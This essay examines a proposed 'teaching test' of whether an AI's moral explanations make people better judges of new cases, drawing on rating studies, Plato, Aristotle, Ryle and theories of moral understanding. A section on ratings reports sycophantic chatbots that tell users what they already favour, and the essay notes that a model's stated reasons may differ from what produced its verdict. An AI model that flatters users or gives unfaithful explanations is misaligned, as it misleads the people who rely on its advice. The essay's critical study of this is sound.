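# Whether AI moral explanations make people better judges of new cases

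## The problem of judging an AI's moral judgment, and a test by teaching

The teaching test is a proposed way to find out whether an AI judges moral questions better than the people who consult it. It is based on the expectation that a better moral judge should be able to give explanations that improve people's unaided judgment of new cases. The test is of interest because there is no agreed set of correct moral answers for marking the AI directly.

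People already ask moral questions of chatbots, which run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce new text. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, the philosopher Seth Lazar thinks these systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the median human, and he expects AI agents to take a growing part in governing people. If he is right, a hospital committee or someone with a family quarrel who disagrees with an AI about a moral question has to decide whether to trust the AI's judgment or their own.

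An AI's answer to a moral question consists of a verdict and an explanation. The verdict is the judgment that an act is right, wrong, permitted or required. The explanation is what the AI says makes the verdict correct. An AI can reach the same verdict as people but explain it differently. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) found that models were good at matching human verdicts but drew on a narrower and differently weighted set of moral grounds. For instance, a model may call an act wrong because it does harm, while the human annotators call it wrong because it is a betrayal.

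### What ratings of AI moral advice measure

Much of the evidence that AI gives good moral advice comes from asking people what they think of the advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) had 900 people rate advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's advice column in the New York Times. Some of the advice was Appiah's and some came from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The raters scored GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Perceived nuance was the only measure without a significant difference, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*. In a companion study, 501 American adults preferred moral explanations from the older GPT-3.5-turbo to those of other participants, again by small margins.

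In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), no group of raters preferred the columnist's advice to GPT-4's, including a small panel of scholars and clergy, who may catch flaws that lay raters miss. The study put 20 dilemmas from the same column to this panel, MBA students and people recruited online. It gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies as a model of style and hid the source of each piece of advice. When they had to choose, the online raters took the AI's advice 59.6% of the time, the scholars and clergy 55.5% and the students 51.3%. Only the online raters' figure differs reliably from 50%.

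Other studies use a moral Turing test. In Alan Turing's original test, a computer passes if judges cannot tell its answers from a person's. In the comparative moral version, judges decide whose answers are morally better. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages about why some act was or was not wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and the other was the best of 68 undergraduates' attempts. Before they knew that a computer was involved, participants agreed more with GPT-4's passages and found them more intelligent, rational, trustworthy and fair, but not more compassionate. Once the researchers told them about the computer, 80% picked out its passages more often than not.

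These results are consistent and probably reflect something good in the advice, but they are weak evidence that the advice is correct. In one of Aharoni and colleagues' pairs, about a man who robs a passerby at gunpoint to buy drugs, both passages call the robbery wrong. Because the verdicts were the same, raters could prefer the computer's passage only for its reasons or its wording, and the wording may have mattered a lot. GPT-4's passages were on average a quarter longer than the students'. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025), attributes the apparent superiority to style. Aharoni and colleagues concede that style and content are hard to separate.

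People's ratings also depend on who they think wrote the advice. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 participants, people chose the AI's advice over Appiah's 53.7% of the time when they did not know who had written which, and 46.8% when they did. The advice was identical in both conditions, so its correctness cannot have changed. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, found a similar effect among 230 participants. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that will kill five others, people agreed more with a language model's justifications than with human ones. Yet across the study they agreed less with justifications they believed a machine had written, whether or not one had.

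A greater worry is that people may reward an adviser for agreeing with them. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, others with another participant. People rated the chatbot higher than the human advisers for trustworthiness and quality of advice by around 0.9 of a standard deviation, a large gap in psychology. The chatbot also affirmed what they were inclined to do in 87% of conversations, against 47% for the humans. When the researchers put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. When it suggested a sum in conversation, the average was £36.70, almost exactly what the human advisers suggested.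 So the advice that people rated so highly had shifted a long way toward what they already favoured.

A flattering model can harm its users in ways that their ratings don't show. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants who discussed a conflict with a flattering model rated its responses higher in quality and trusted it more than participants who used a less flattering one, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. The problem does not seem limited to moral questions. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants judged AI advisers more reliable than human ones, although the human advisers showed most clearly that arguing for the truth was more persuasive.

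In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that nobody should assume crowd workers' quick impressions are more reliable than Appiah's long thought. That seems right, though Appiah could still be wrong. The deeper problem is that a rater who marks advice as "correct" is using the same moral judgment that the advice is supposed to improve on. Ratings still have some value, because people can recognize a good reason they would never have come up with, much as they can follow a proof they could not have found. But people can also get that feeling of recognition from a bad reason that is well written, and a rating records only the feeling.

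### Why morality has no answer key

In chess and medicine, observers can use results to decide whether to trust an expert, without having to follow the expert's reasoning. If a chess program wins, they can trust its moves even when no grandmaster understands them. They can also trust a doctor's unusual prescription if the patients recover.

Suppose a dying patient asks her doctor for the truth about her condition, and the doctor tells her a reassuring lie to spare her distress. An AI judges that the lie is wrong because it takes from her decisions that only she can make, such as whether to go through another round of treatment or whom to see while there is time. Later events would not settle whether the AI is right. She might die more calmly than she would have otherwise, or her family might find out and be furious. People can establish these facts, but the doctor could accept all of them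 and still think that a calm death was worth the lost decisions. The doctor and the AI disagree about how much each of those counts.

Philosophers and computer scientists would say that morality lacks a ground truth, meaning an agreed set of correct answers that can be checked independently. Even people who believe in objective moral truths face this difficulty, because it concerns what people can check. Without a ground truth, most of the usual ways of checking an expert don't work. Somebody has to know which past answers were correct to compile a track record. Credentials depend on the judgment of whoever awards them, which also needs checking. A layperson can listen to two experts argue, but has to decide who argued better, and the more fluent speaker has the same advantage there that the ratings studies found.

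Agreement among experts is no better a test, since moral experts disagree. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes how a medical ethicist trained MedEthEx, an early AI adviser for doctors, by going through scenarios such as a patient who refuses treatment. For each possible response, she scored how strongly four duties, including respect for autonomy and beneficence, bore on it, and then said which response was right. The program worked out a rule that reproduced all her answers and applied it to new cases. It needed one definite answer per training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, MedEthEx would predict what that one ethicist would say, and its training data gave no way to check whether she was right.

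Developers could instead score an AI by how often its verdicts match those of a large number of people. This works tolerably well for catching a bad moral judge, but poorly for finding one that judges better than people, because such an AI would sometimes disagree with them and each disagreement would count as an error. The highest score would go to an AI that made the same mistakes as people.

Lazar and his colleagues ask whether a model's response is reasonable, meaning that it is well reasoned and falls within a socially acceptable range, which avoids assuming right answers. *Discerning What Matters*, one of the group's early studies, by Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, compared models' moral analyses with those of non-experts and professional philosophers. Judges who did not know the source liked the models' work at least as well as the humans'. But Lazar says his group doubted how much weight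 such preferences deserve, because length and style often sway them. A standard of reasonableness can separate competent from incompetent reasoning, but it helps less with the doctor's lie, where someone has to choose between two well-reasoned and acceptable answers that conflict.

People who need an AI's moral advice cannot confirm that its verdicts are right, because anyone who could confirm them would have little need of the advice. Philosophers call this the credentials problem.

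### The teaching test

The test is meant to avoid this problem by examining how the AI's explanations affect the people who hear them. It draws on philosophical work about moral expertise, the psychology of learning, and experiments with AI advice. It has three steps.

1. The AI gives its verdicts on a number of taught cases and explains them. A taught case is one that the learner discusses with the AI or reads its explanation of. The doctor's lie is an example.
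2. The experimenters take the AI away, along with any record of what it wrote.
3. The learner judges held-out cases alone. These are new cases, which neither the AI nor the teaching material has discussed.

The second step takes the AI away to test for deference, which means holding a moral belief because someone else holds it and not because of the reasons for it. A learner who thinks the doctor acted wrongly only because the AI gave that verdict is deferring. With the AI at hand, such a learner could give excellent verdicts by repeating the AI's. *Limitations of Computational Morality* cites the philosopher Sven Nyholm's remark that it is easier to use AI to act as if one had some special intelligence than to be truly enhanced by it.

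Held-out cases guard against a second shortcut, imitation, in which a learner reproduces the AI's verdicts or wording without grasping the reasons behind them. An imitator might remember that the AI condemned the doctor, pick up the phrase "decisions that only she can make", and then condemn every lie in a hospital. The test is meant to measure moral understanding, which is grasping why an act is right or wrong well enough to use the same reasons in other cases. A learner who understands the verdict on the doctor could spot the same wrong in a case without illness or lying, such as when a lawyer quietly lets a deadline pass so that a client never gets to choose whether to appeal.

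Transfer is the effect of the teaching on held-out cases. It is near if those cases resemble the taught ones (another doctor, another comforting lie) and far if they share only the underlying reason, as the lawyer's case does. Far transfer is more informative, because an imitator can judge near cases correctly from surface resemblance alone.

New cases can also reveal differences between explanations that look equally good on the original case. Suppose a second AI says the doctor's lie is wrong because hospital rules forbid it. This AI reaches the same verdict as the first, and a rater might find its explanation clear and sensible. But a learner who relies on that explanation will have no basis for judging the lawyer's case, and will wrongly approve of the same lie in any hospital whose rules require it.

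Suppose one group studies the taught cases with the AI's explanations while a comparable group thinks through the same cases without them. Both then judge 20 held-out cases. If the first group gets 15 right on average and the second 12, and the first group still leads on the far cases, the AI passes the test.

The AI passes the test only if its explanations raise the learner's accuracy, the share of cases on which the learner's verdict matches a standard fixed independently of the AI. The agreement rate, the share of cases on which the learner's verdict matches the AI's, is the easiest thing to count. But a rise in agreement shows only that the AI has spread its opinions, which a persuasive AI with bad judgment could also do. Without a moral ground truth, the standard has to be a substitute, such as settled cases, on which careful people of differing views agree.

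An AI could fail in several ways. The two groups might do equally well, which would mean the explanations added nothing to what people can work out for themselves. The taught group might do better only on near cases, because it learned something about doctors and lies but little about the reason. Or the taught group might do worse than the group without the AI, and it could well rate the explanations very highly anyway. Learners might do worse because they apply a striking reason where it does not belong, for example by condemning a man for lying to his wife about her surprise party.

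## Whether the ability to teach shows better judgment

The idea of judging advisers by their pupils goes back at least to Plato. In the *Laches* (trans. W.R.M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes*, 1924), two fathers, Lysimachus and Melesias, want advice on bringing up their sons, including whether the boys should learn to fight in armour. They consult two generals, Nicias and Laches, who disagree. Lysimachus asks Socrates to cast the deciding vote, but Socrates replies that knowledge should settle the question, not a majority. The fathers then face the credentials problem, because they must work out who has that knowledge.

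In Plato's *Laches*, Socrates proposes to judge advisers by results. He wants each one either to name his teachers, who must have been good men with a record of improving the young, or to point to people who are generally agreed to owe their goodness to him. Socrates would trust a self-taught expert only after seeing good work in several cases. He also warns the generals against making their first attempt at teaching on their friends' sons, which he compares to learning pottery by starting with a wine-jar.

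If we test people's moral judgment by whether they can teach it, we still need a way to tell whether their pupils' judgment has improved. The sophist Protagoras faced the same problem. According to the philosopher Mary Midgley, he promised to teach virtue for a fixed price and guaranteed to repay the fee if the teaching failed. Such a guarantee is worth little if the pupil is the only judge of whether the teaching failed.

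The generals never produce the pupils they have improved, and Socrates turns to a question he considers more basic. He argues that anyone who knows how to make a thing better by adding something to it must know what that something is. For morality, that would mean first working out what goodness is, which is the answer key people lack. The teaching test uses the approach Socrates dropped, judging teachers by whether their pupils improve.

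Aristotle gives a reason to treat the ability to teach as evidence of knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Episteme and Techne*, he contrasts two kinds of healer in the *Metaphysics*. One has experience, and remembers that a remedy helped Callias, Socrates and many others. The other has a craft, and knows that the remedy helps everyone of a certain type with a certain fever, and why. Aristotle adds that being able to teach is in general the sign of knowing. The healer with experience can tell a pupil what worked for Callias, but a pupil who learns the cause can treat a stranger. Similarly, someone who learns only that the doctor's comforting lie was wrong has learned about one doctor. *Aristotle's Notion of Teaching* (Cochran, 2020) interprets Aristotle as thinking that the teacher's work is complete when students can give the whole account themselves.

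In the passage of the *Metaphysics* that the Logic Museum reproduces, Aristotle says that people with experience succeed more often than people who have theory without experience, because a physician treats a particular person, such as Callias, and not mankind in general. So someone could teach medicine well and still be a worse doctor than a colleague who cannot explain anything. Aristotle treats the ability to teach as a sign of knowing causes, but the teaching test works only if that ability is also a sign of better verdicts.

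### Good men with ordinary sons

The classic objection also comes from Plato. In the *Meno* (1924), Socrates reminds the politician Anytus that the most admired men in Athens failed to pass on their goodness. Themistocles had his son Cleophantus trained until he could throw a javelin while standing on a horse's back, but nobody ever said that Cleophantus was as good a man as his father. Pericles' sons excelled only in riding and music. Socrates also names Lysimachus, son of Aristeides, and Melesias, son of Thucydides (a politician, not the historian), the two fathers who ask for help in the *Laches*. He argues that such men had the money, connections and desire to make their sons good, so they would have found a way if anyone could teach virtue.

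Socrates' list of fathers and sons is weaker evidence than he suggests. It covers only a handful of families, and nobody knows how Cleophantus would have turned out with a worse father. Knowing a subject may also not be enough to teach it. As Cochran reads Aristotle, teaching also requires a separate capacity to teach and a receptive student. Themistocles may have known a great deal about acting well but taught it badly, or Cleophantus may have been more interested in riding than in learning it.

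Near the end of the *Meno*, Plato has Socrates suggest another explanation, which is more troubling for the teaching test. Socrates says that a man who has never been to Larisa, but correctly believes that a certain road leads there, will guide travellers just as well as someone who knows the way. Right opinions differ from knowledge because people are liable to lose them until they work out why they are true. On this account, Themistocles and the others governed by right opinion, much as soothsayers say true things without understanding them, and so they could not make anyone else like themselves. Plato may not have believed this. Stone (2010) argues in *On the Teaching of Virtue in Plato's Meno* that Plato endorsed neither this conclusion nor the dialogue's earlier one, that virtue is knowledge and therefore teachable. Even so, Themistocles could have been the best judge in Athens and failed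 a teaching test.

The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle returned to the puzzle in his 1972 essay "Can Virtue Be Taught?". Part of the answer is that people learn many things by practice. Myers (2009) recounts, in *Repertoires and abilities*, Ryle's point that the most eloquent lectures on the piano will not enable a child to play it. But swimming and golf also take practice, and they have professional teachers, whereas a professional tutor in modesty seems ridiculous. In *Gilbert Ryle and the Ethical Impetus for Know-How*, Dougherty (2020) sets out Ryle's explanation that becoming good is mostly a matter of coming to care about certain things. Children learn to care partly from their parents' tone of voice, which is different for a wrong than for a blunder. A teacher who faked indignation for a pupil's benefit could teach only pretence. Ryle concludes that this kind of learning makes people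 honourable, and that they come to know something only as a consequence.

If Ryle is right, no AI can make people good by explaining things to them, but the teaching test requires less. A learner might see that the lawyer who let the deadline pass wronged his client, and then treat her own clients the same way. In 1940 Ryle had distinguished two ways of knowing a moral principle. As Dougherty describes them, people know a principle "academically" if they can state it readily and where it is relevant, and "operatively" if they also act on it and feel guilty when they don't. Verdicts on held-out cases show academic knowledge at most, which is enough if the question is only who judges better.

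But caring still matters, because it affects what people notice. Someone who doesn't much mind whether clients make their own decisions may never notice that the lawyer's silence took a decision away from one, however clearly an AI has explained the doctor's lie. So an explanation addressed only to the intellect may well transfer badly to new cases. Ryle made fun of philosophers who separate intellect, will and feelings in this way, like floors of a department store.

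### The argument in four premises

Plato, Aristotle and Ryle were asking about virtue and knowledge in general. To get from there to a test of whether an AI judges better than people, a defender of the test needs something like these premises:

1. A better moral judge responds to reasons that others miss or underrate.
2. The judge can put those reasons into words.
3. A learner who grasps the reasons judges new cases better.
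4. Worse judges rarely produce the same gain.

Premises 1 to 3 give us reason to expect a better judge to pass, and so to lower our opinion of an AI that fails. But they do not rule out that everyone else would pass too. Without premise 4 to rule that out, a pass would not be evidence of better judgment.

### Good judges who would fail

An AI can reach better verdicts than people without seeing any reasons they miss. A hospital committee might decide carefully at nine in the morning and carelessly at six in the evening. An AI that applied the committee's own morning standards all day would judge better because it never got tired, but it would have no new reasons to teach. It would probably fail the test, even though the committee would benefit from consulting it later in the day. The same is true of an AI whose only advantage is that it has no friends to favour.

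Other good judges respond to reasons but cannot say what they are. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient who has agreed to an operation is giving in to her family, but be unable to say what she noticed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in Plato's *Laws*, where doctors who are slaves work from experience and offer no account of what they do, while doctors to free citizens explain the treatment to their patients. Ryle would have added that some of what the nurse knows is a skill, which she could pass on only by training someone at the bedside. An AI could be in the nurse's position. It might have learned from a great many examples to sort cases well by features it cannot describe, and the reasons it states need not be the ones that produced its verdict.

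Experts who can talk about their work may still be poor teachers. In *Bothered by abstraction*, Hinds, Patterson and Pfeffer (2001) had experts and beginners instruct novices in wiring an electronic circuit. The experts made more abstract and advanced statements than the beginners, and fewer concrete ones. Such statements may not help a novice much who needs to know where a particular wire goes. In the teaching test, a very general explanation of the doctor's lie might leave a learner unsure what to say about the next doctor, but the learner needs general reasons to judge far cases such as the lawyer's.

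The evidence that most challenges the test comes from *Tips From the Top*. In that series of studies, with 8,693 adults, participants played a game after reading advice from earlier players. Advice from the best players helped no more than anyone else's. Recipients believed it had helped more, although they didn't know how well their advisers had played. The best players had given more advice, and *Tips From the Top* suggests that people mistook quantity for quality, much as GPT-4's longer passages may have swayed the raters in the previous section.

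A correlation runs both ways, so if playing well does not predict giving useful advice, giving useful advice does not predict playing well, and a teaching test would be useless for finding the best players. Moral judgment may be different. One of the games was Word Scramble, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. Skill at a word game presumably depends largely on quickness, which a written tip cannot pass on, whereas a moral explanation gives the learner the consideration that is supposed to make the verdict correct. This is a reason to hope that the ability to teach does track moral judgment, but it is not a finding. The Psychologist also notes that the players might have got more from the longer advice with time to absorb it, and that the researchers do not deny that performance is sometimes a good guide.

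A good judge may also fail to teach because of the learner. Ryle held that pupils have not learned even a simple thing until they can go on in their own way, according to Dougherty's annotated bibliography *Gilbert Ryle*. A learner may follow every sentence about the doctor's lie and still be unable to do this. Some moral insights may be too hard for people. More often, perhaps, a learner will grasp that the patient lost decisions that were hers to make, but not how heavily that counts against a few weeks of distress. The learner would then improve on easy cases but not on hard ones. Aristotle said that even the intellectual virtues, which come mostly from teaching, need experience and time, and an hour with a chatbot provides little of either.

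### Poor judges who would pass

A teacher's own performance is not a reliable guide to what his pupils gain. Swimmers are often faster than their coaches, but a coach at the side of the pool can see an elbow drop that the swimmer cannot feel. In Plato's *Laches*, Laches does judge teachers by their own performance. He mocks professional instructors in armed combat because none of them has ever distinguished himself in war. He once saw one of them, Stesilaus, go into a sea fight with a scythe fixed to a spear. It caught in the rigging of a passing ship, and Stesilaus ran along his own deck clinging to the shaft while both crews laughed. Laches concludes that the skill is not worth learning.

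Moral coaching could work in the same way. A man who handles his own family quarrels badly may notice at once that his friend has told her whole story without mentioning what her sister wanted. Talking to him may help her judge better, but she would be unwise to adopt his verdicts. The philosopher Julia Driver, in an article that Dougherty lists, argues that there are at least three forms of moral expertise, and the article's title mentions judgment, practice and analysis. If someone can be good at one of these without being good at the others, an AI could pass the teaching test through skill at analysing cases and still be mediocre at deciding them.

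A helper might not need to analyse anything. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (1921 translation), Socrates compares himself to a midwife. He calls himself "sterile in point of wisdom" and says that his companions make wonderful progress without learning anything from him, because they find the ideas in themselves. A chatbot could do some of this by asking learners which other people an act affects, or whether they would accept the same treatment. Practice with such questions might help learners judge new cases better, even if the chatbot had no view on those cases.

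Socrates was probably too modest, since he also claims to be able to test whether a young man's idea is genuine or a mere image, which takes a good deal of judgment. Similarly, in the *Meno* he teaches geometry to an uneducated slave by questioning him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno* treats the lesson as an illustration of how people can learn things without being taught, but Socrates knew the geometry and chose his questions accordingly. An AI whose questions would fit any case could also help learners, and counting that as evidence of better judgment would be a false positive. To detect this, a study would need to compare the AI's learners with people who work through a fixed list of questions, not just with people who think through the cases alone.

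A textbook can improve a reader's judgment without having any of its own. A student who reads a good introduction to medical ethics, which explains why doctors should not deceive patients, may well judge new cases better, but the book only passes on the judgment of the people who worked out the reasons. A language model that has learned from many such books could do the same. The student may benefit either way, but a committee deciding whether to trust the model on a case that no textbook covers needs to know whether the model has judgment of its own. Picking out which familiar reason bears on an unfamiliar case does take judgment, so an AI that teaches well from unfamiliar cases provides better evidence of judgment than one that recites the standard reasons about standard cases.

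In the *Meno*, Plato mentions that the sophist Gorgias, who claimed only to make people good speakers, laughed at colleagues who promised to teach virtue. Eloquence alone could raise learners' accuracy, even though the experimenters fix the standard independently of the AI. If the standard consists of settled cases, ordinary judgment is enough to get most of them right. An eloquent AI with ordinary judgment could then raise careless learners' scores by making them attend to reasons they already half accepted. The same eloquence might pull people towards a bad principle just as easily, and a test on settled cases could miss that if the principle misled them only in other kinds of cases.

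### How much a result should change someone's mind

The ability to teach is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for better judgment. The nurse judges well and would fail, and the textbook would pass. A result can still be evidence, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives its strength:

P(better | pass) = P(pass | better) × P(better) ÷ P(pass)

Here P(better) is the probability, before the test, that the AI judges better than people, and P(better | pass) is that probability after it has passed. P(pass | better) is the chance that the AI passes if it judges better than people. P(pass) is the overall chance of a pass, including passes by AIs that judge no better.

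These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose 30 out of 100 AIs judge better than people, so the starting probability for any one of them is 0.3. If better judges pass 60% of the time, 18 of the 30 pass. If the others pass 20% of the time, 14 of the 70 pass. Better judges then make up 18 of the 32 AIs that pass, so a pass raises the probability to 0.56. They make up 12 of the 68 that fail, so a failure lowers it to 0.18.

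Now suppose the other 70 are skilled persuaders who pass half the time. They produce 35 passes, so a pass raises the probability only to 18/53, or 0.34. The experiment could look the same in both situations, with the same learners gaining the same number of correct verdicts. The table adds two more possibilities, also starting from 0.3.

| Better judges pass | Others pass | Probability after a pass | Probability after a failure |
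|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 60% | 50% | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 90% | 20% | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.84 | 0.15 |

A pass is much stronger evidence of good judgment when fewer poor judges can pass. Cutting their pass rate from 20% to 5% strengthens that evidence more than raising the better judges' rate from 60% to 90%. Helping good judges to pass, for instance by giving learners more time, mainly makes a failure more informative. Experimenters who want to know whether to trust an AI's verdicts should therefore worry most about textbooks, questioners and persuaders.

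The final probability also depends on the starting one. Someone who already agrees with Lazar that these systems probably reason better than the median human might start at 0.6 instead of 0.3. The same pass would then raise their probability to 0.82, compared with 0.56 for the first person. Repeating the test with new cases could bring their estimates closer together. A second pass would raise the first person's probability to 0.79 if the two results were independent. But an AI that passed the first time because it was eloquent would probably pass again for the same reason, and then the second result would add much less evidence.

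Experimenters could replace some of these guesses with measurements. Before testing an AI whose judgment is in doubt, they could run the same test on a textbook, a fixed list of questions and an eloquent model deliberately given ordinary judgment, and count how often each one passes.

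## Understanding a moral reason, and ways of imitating it

A learner who does well at judging cases that an AI's lesson left out may have understood the AI's reasons, or may only have picked up a habit that happens to give the right verdicts. To tell which, experimenters need an account of what people can do once they understand a moral reason. Philosophers have developed one in some detail while debating moral testimony, in which people accept a moral claim on the speaker's word.

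### Six abilities

The philosopher Alison Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, treats moral understanding as understanding why a moral claim is true. Call the claim p and the reason for it q. In the case of the dying patient, p is that the doctor's reassuring lie was wrong, and q is that it took from her decisions that only she could make. Someone who understands why p believes both of these things and can, in suitable circumstances:

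1. follow another person's explanation of why p;
2. explain why p in her own words;
3. conclude from q that p is true, or probably true;
4. conclude from q′ that p′ is true, or probably true, where p′ and q′ are similar to p and q but not identical;
5. give q as the explanation on learning that p;
6. give q′ as the explanation on learning that p′.

When the lawyer quietly let a deadline pass, his silence took away the client's choice about an appeal. A learner who hears this should conclude that he acted wrongly, which is ability 4. A learner who hears only that he acted wrongly should be able to point to the lost choice, which is ability 6. *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (Croce, 2019) reports that Hills regards all six abilities as necessary for understanding and probably sufficient. People have these abilities to different degrees, so they can understand a reason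 more or less well.

The list nearly specifies what the teaching test should measure. Abilities 4 and 6 are about new cases, and experimenters can test both by asking for a verdict on a held-out case and then for the reason. The other four are about the taught case, where a good memory helps a lot. A learner can repeat the reason the doctor's lie was wrong if the AI told her five minutes ago. Putting the reason in her own words takes more effort, but a skilled paraphraser can do that with a sentence she only half understands.

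The list leaves experimenters to decide how different the new case should be, since "similar but not identical" covers both near cases and far ones. They would also have to decide whether the learner must find the reason herself. In ability 4 she already has q′ and only has to draw the conclusion, but in real situations the reason isn't picked out in advance. The client's file might mention the deadline, the fees, the lawyer's holiday and the weakness of the appeal, and the learner would have to notice that a choice had disappeared. A good held-out case should therefore describe the events and leave the learner to find what matters in them.

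The words "or probably true" raise a further difficulty, because a reason can support a verdict without guaranteeing it. The doctor's lie takes decisions away from the patient, which counts against it, but it also comforts her, which counts in its favour. A learner could have all six abilities in cases with only one reason and still be unable to judge cases where two reasons conflict.

On Hills's account, nobody can understand why a false claim is true. Suppose an AI teaches that doctors may lie whenever a lie reduces suffering. A learner could follow the explanation, paraphrase it, apply it to new patients and agree with the AI every time. But if such lies are wrong, she does not understand why doctors may tell them. So testing for these abilities does not remove the need for an independent standard of whether the moral claim is true.

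### Learners who judge well but cannot explain

Paulina Sliwa denies that moral understanding requires the ability to explain. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017), she imagines Julie, who is honest and kind and always does the right thing because she responds to the features that matter. When pressed for a reason, Julie may shrug and say that it's just the right thing to do. Sliwa thinks Julie still has deep moral understanding. On her account, the capacity for moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, which she compares to colour vision or perfect pitch. A person with perfect pitch can recognise a note without having any theory of sound.

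Sliwa also argues that people can come to understand a wrong without reasoning about it. Her example is George Orwell's account of an execution in Burma. On the way to the gallows the prisoner stepped aside to avoid a puddle, and at that moment Orwell saw what it meant to destroy a healthy, conscious man. But Sliwa says reasoning may be the only way to find the answer when people face a new situation with strong considerations on both sides, such as deciding who should get the only dose of an untested Ebola drug. She also accepts that skill in explaining can be excellent evidence of understanding, though she denies that understanding consists in that skill.

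Suppose a learner gets 18 of 20 held-out verdicts right but writes "it just seems wrong" under most of them. On Hills's account she lacks a necessary part of understanding, while on Sliwa's she may understand very well. Sliwa's account seems the better guide to scoring the teaching test, because the test is meant to measure whether the AI's explanations improve people's judgment, and this learner's judgment is good. An experimenter who required a good explanation with each verdict would fail her and might underrate the AI that taught her. But her verdicts alone do not show whether she is responding to the features that matter, like Julie, or to something that usually accompanies them. To find out, the experimenter needs cases in which one is present without the other.

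An AI's explanations could produce a learner like this because an explanation can change what people notice, and they may go on noticing it after they have forgotten the explanation. Sliwa describes a similar case, in which a friend asks Julie how to deal with a quarrelsome relative at a family reunion. Julie asks how the arguments usually go and who else will be there. She offers no principles, but the friend comes to see ways of calming things down that she had not thought of.

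Other philosophers have also considered whether moral understanding is more like perception than argument. Belkoniene (2024), in *Moral understanding*, bases the grasp of moral reasons on "moral appreciation", which he connects with the virtues. That fits Ryle's point that people who don't care about something often fail to notice it. Hills (2024), in *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, finds the idea that understanding is moral perception promising, but concludes that it faces a difficult dilemma.

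In Croce's terms, intellectualists think a fully virtuous person must be able to say why an act is right, while anti-intellectualists think it is enough to do the right thing reliably and for the right reasons. Croce does not try to decide between them, but finds Sliwa's argument about Julie compelling and adds that the opposite of Julie also seems possible. Some people explain complicated ideas very well but miss how a reason bears on a verdict when their own interests or prejudices are involved. Sliwa's example is moral philosophers who reason well about fairness but overlook the unequal treatment of women in front of them.

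### Learners who explain well but draw the wrong conclusion

*The Object of Moral Understanding* (Dishaw 2024, *Ergo*) gives a more extreme example. A hedge fund manager is thinking of buying the rights to a medicine that many people desperately need, then raising its price. He can explain that this would be wrong because the patients could reasonably reject any principle that let him profit at the expense of their health. But he then questions whether he has to justify his actions to them, and concludes that he should raise the price.

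Dishaw argues that the manager lacks some moral understanding as well as concern. Dishaw describes a second manager, who concludes that he should not raise the price but raises it anyway for the money. This second manager reasons soundly and fails only in motivation. The original manager never reaches that conclusion, so his thinking is mistaken too. Dishaw infers that explaining why an act is wrong is different from seeing what its wrongness means for what to do, and that moral understanding includes both.

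The manager would do well on a teaching test that asked only whether acts were wrong, but badly on one that asked what the person in the case should do. An experimenter could ask both questions with little extra effort. If an AI's learners improved only at judging wrongness, what it taught them would be of limited use. Most learners are probably not as cold as the manager, but they might well learn to label acts correctly without changing their ideas about what to do.

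Dishaw also describes someone who understands a good deal and still gets the verdict wrong. Anna, a journalist, is about to leave for a conflict zone. If she tells her family where she is going, they will lose sleep worrying, but to keep it from them she will have to lie. She thinks it over carefully and decides to lie. Dishaw stipulates that she ought to tell the truth. Anna cannot understand why telling the truth is right, because she doesn't believe it is. But she noticed both considerations and correctly judged which choice each one supported, so it would be harsh to say she understands nothing.

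Anna's colleague Xavier faces the same choice but gives no weight to his family's worry, perhaps because he is so excited about the trip. If this led him to tell them everything, he would do the right thing and Anna would not, although she understands the situation better, so a single verdict is a poor measure of understanding. Over many cases, Xavier should get some wrong, because other people's distress should sometimes be decisive. Experimenters could also ask learners what counts for and against each act before asking for a verdict, which would give Anna credit for the reasons she recognizes.

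### Whether words can pass on understanding

The teaching test is worth running only if an AI can help people understand moral reasons mostly through words. Hills is doubtful. She compares moral understanding to know-how, such as riding a bicycle, which people develop through practice and usually cannot get by listening to someone. In an example from Hills that Sliwa discusses, Mary has thought a lot about vegetarianism and tells Eleanor that eating meat is wrong because modern farming is cruel. If Mary is right, Eleanor now knows that eating meat is wrong and why. But she cannot say what follows for animals that farmers treat better, or for fish.

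Jones and Schroeter (2014), in *Co-deliberation, Joint Decision, and Testimony about Reasons*, agree that a person can know a reason without grasping how it supports the conclusion. They imagine someone who has learned from others that solidarity with fellow union members is a reason to strike now, but does not see why it outweighs the other considerations. This person cannot decide rightly in similar but somewhat different situations, and has to keep asking others.

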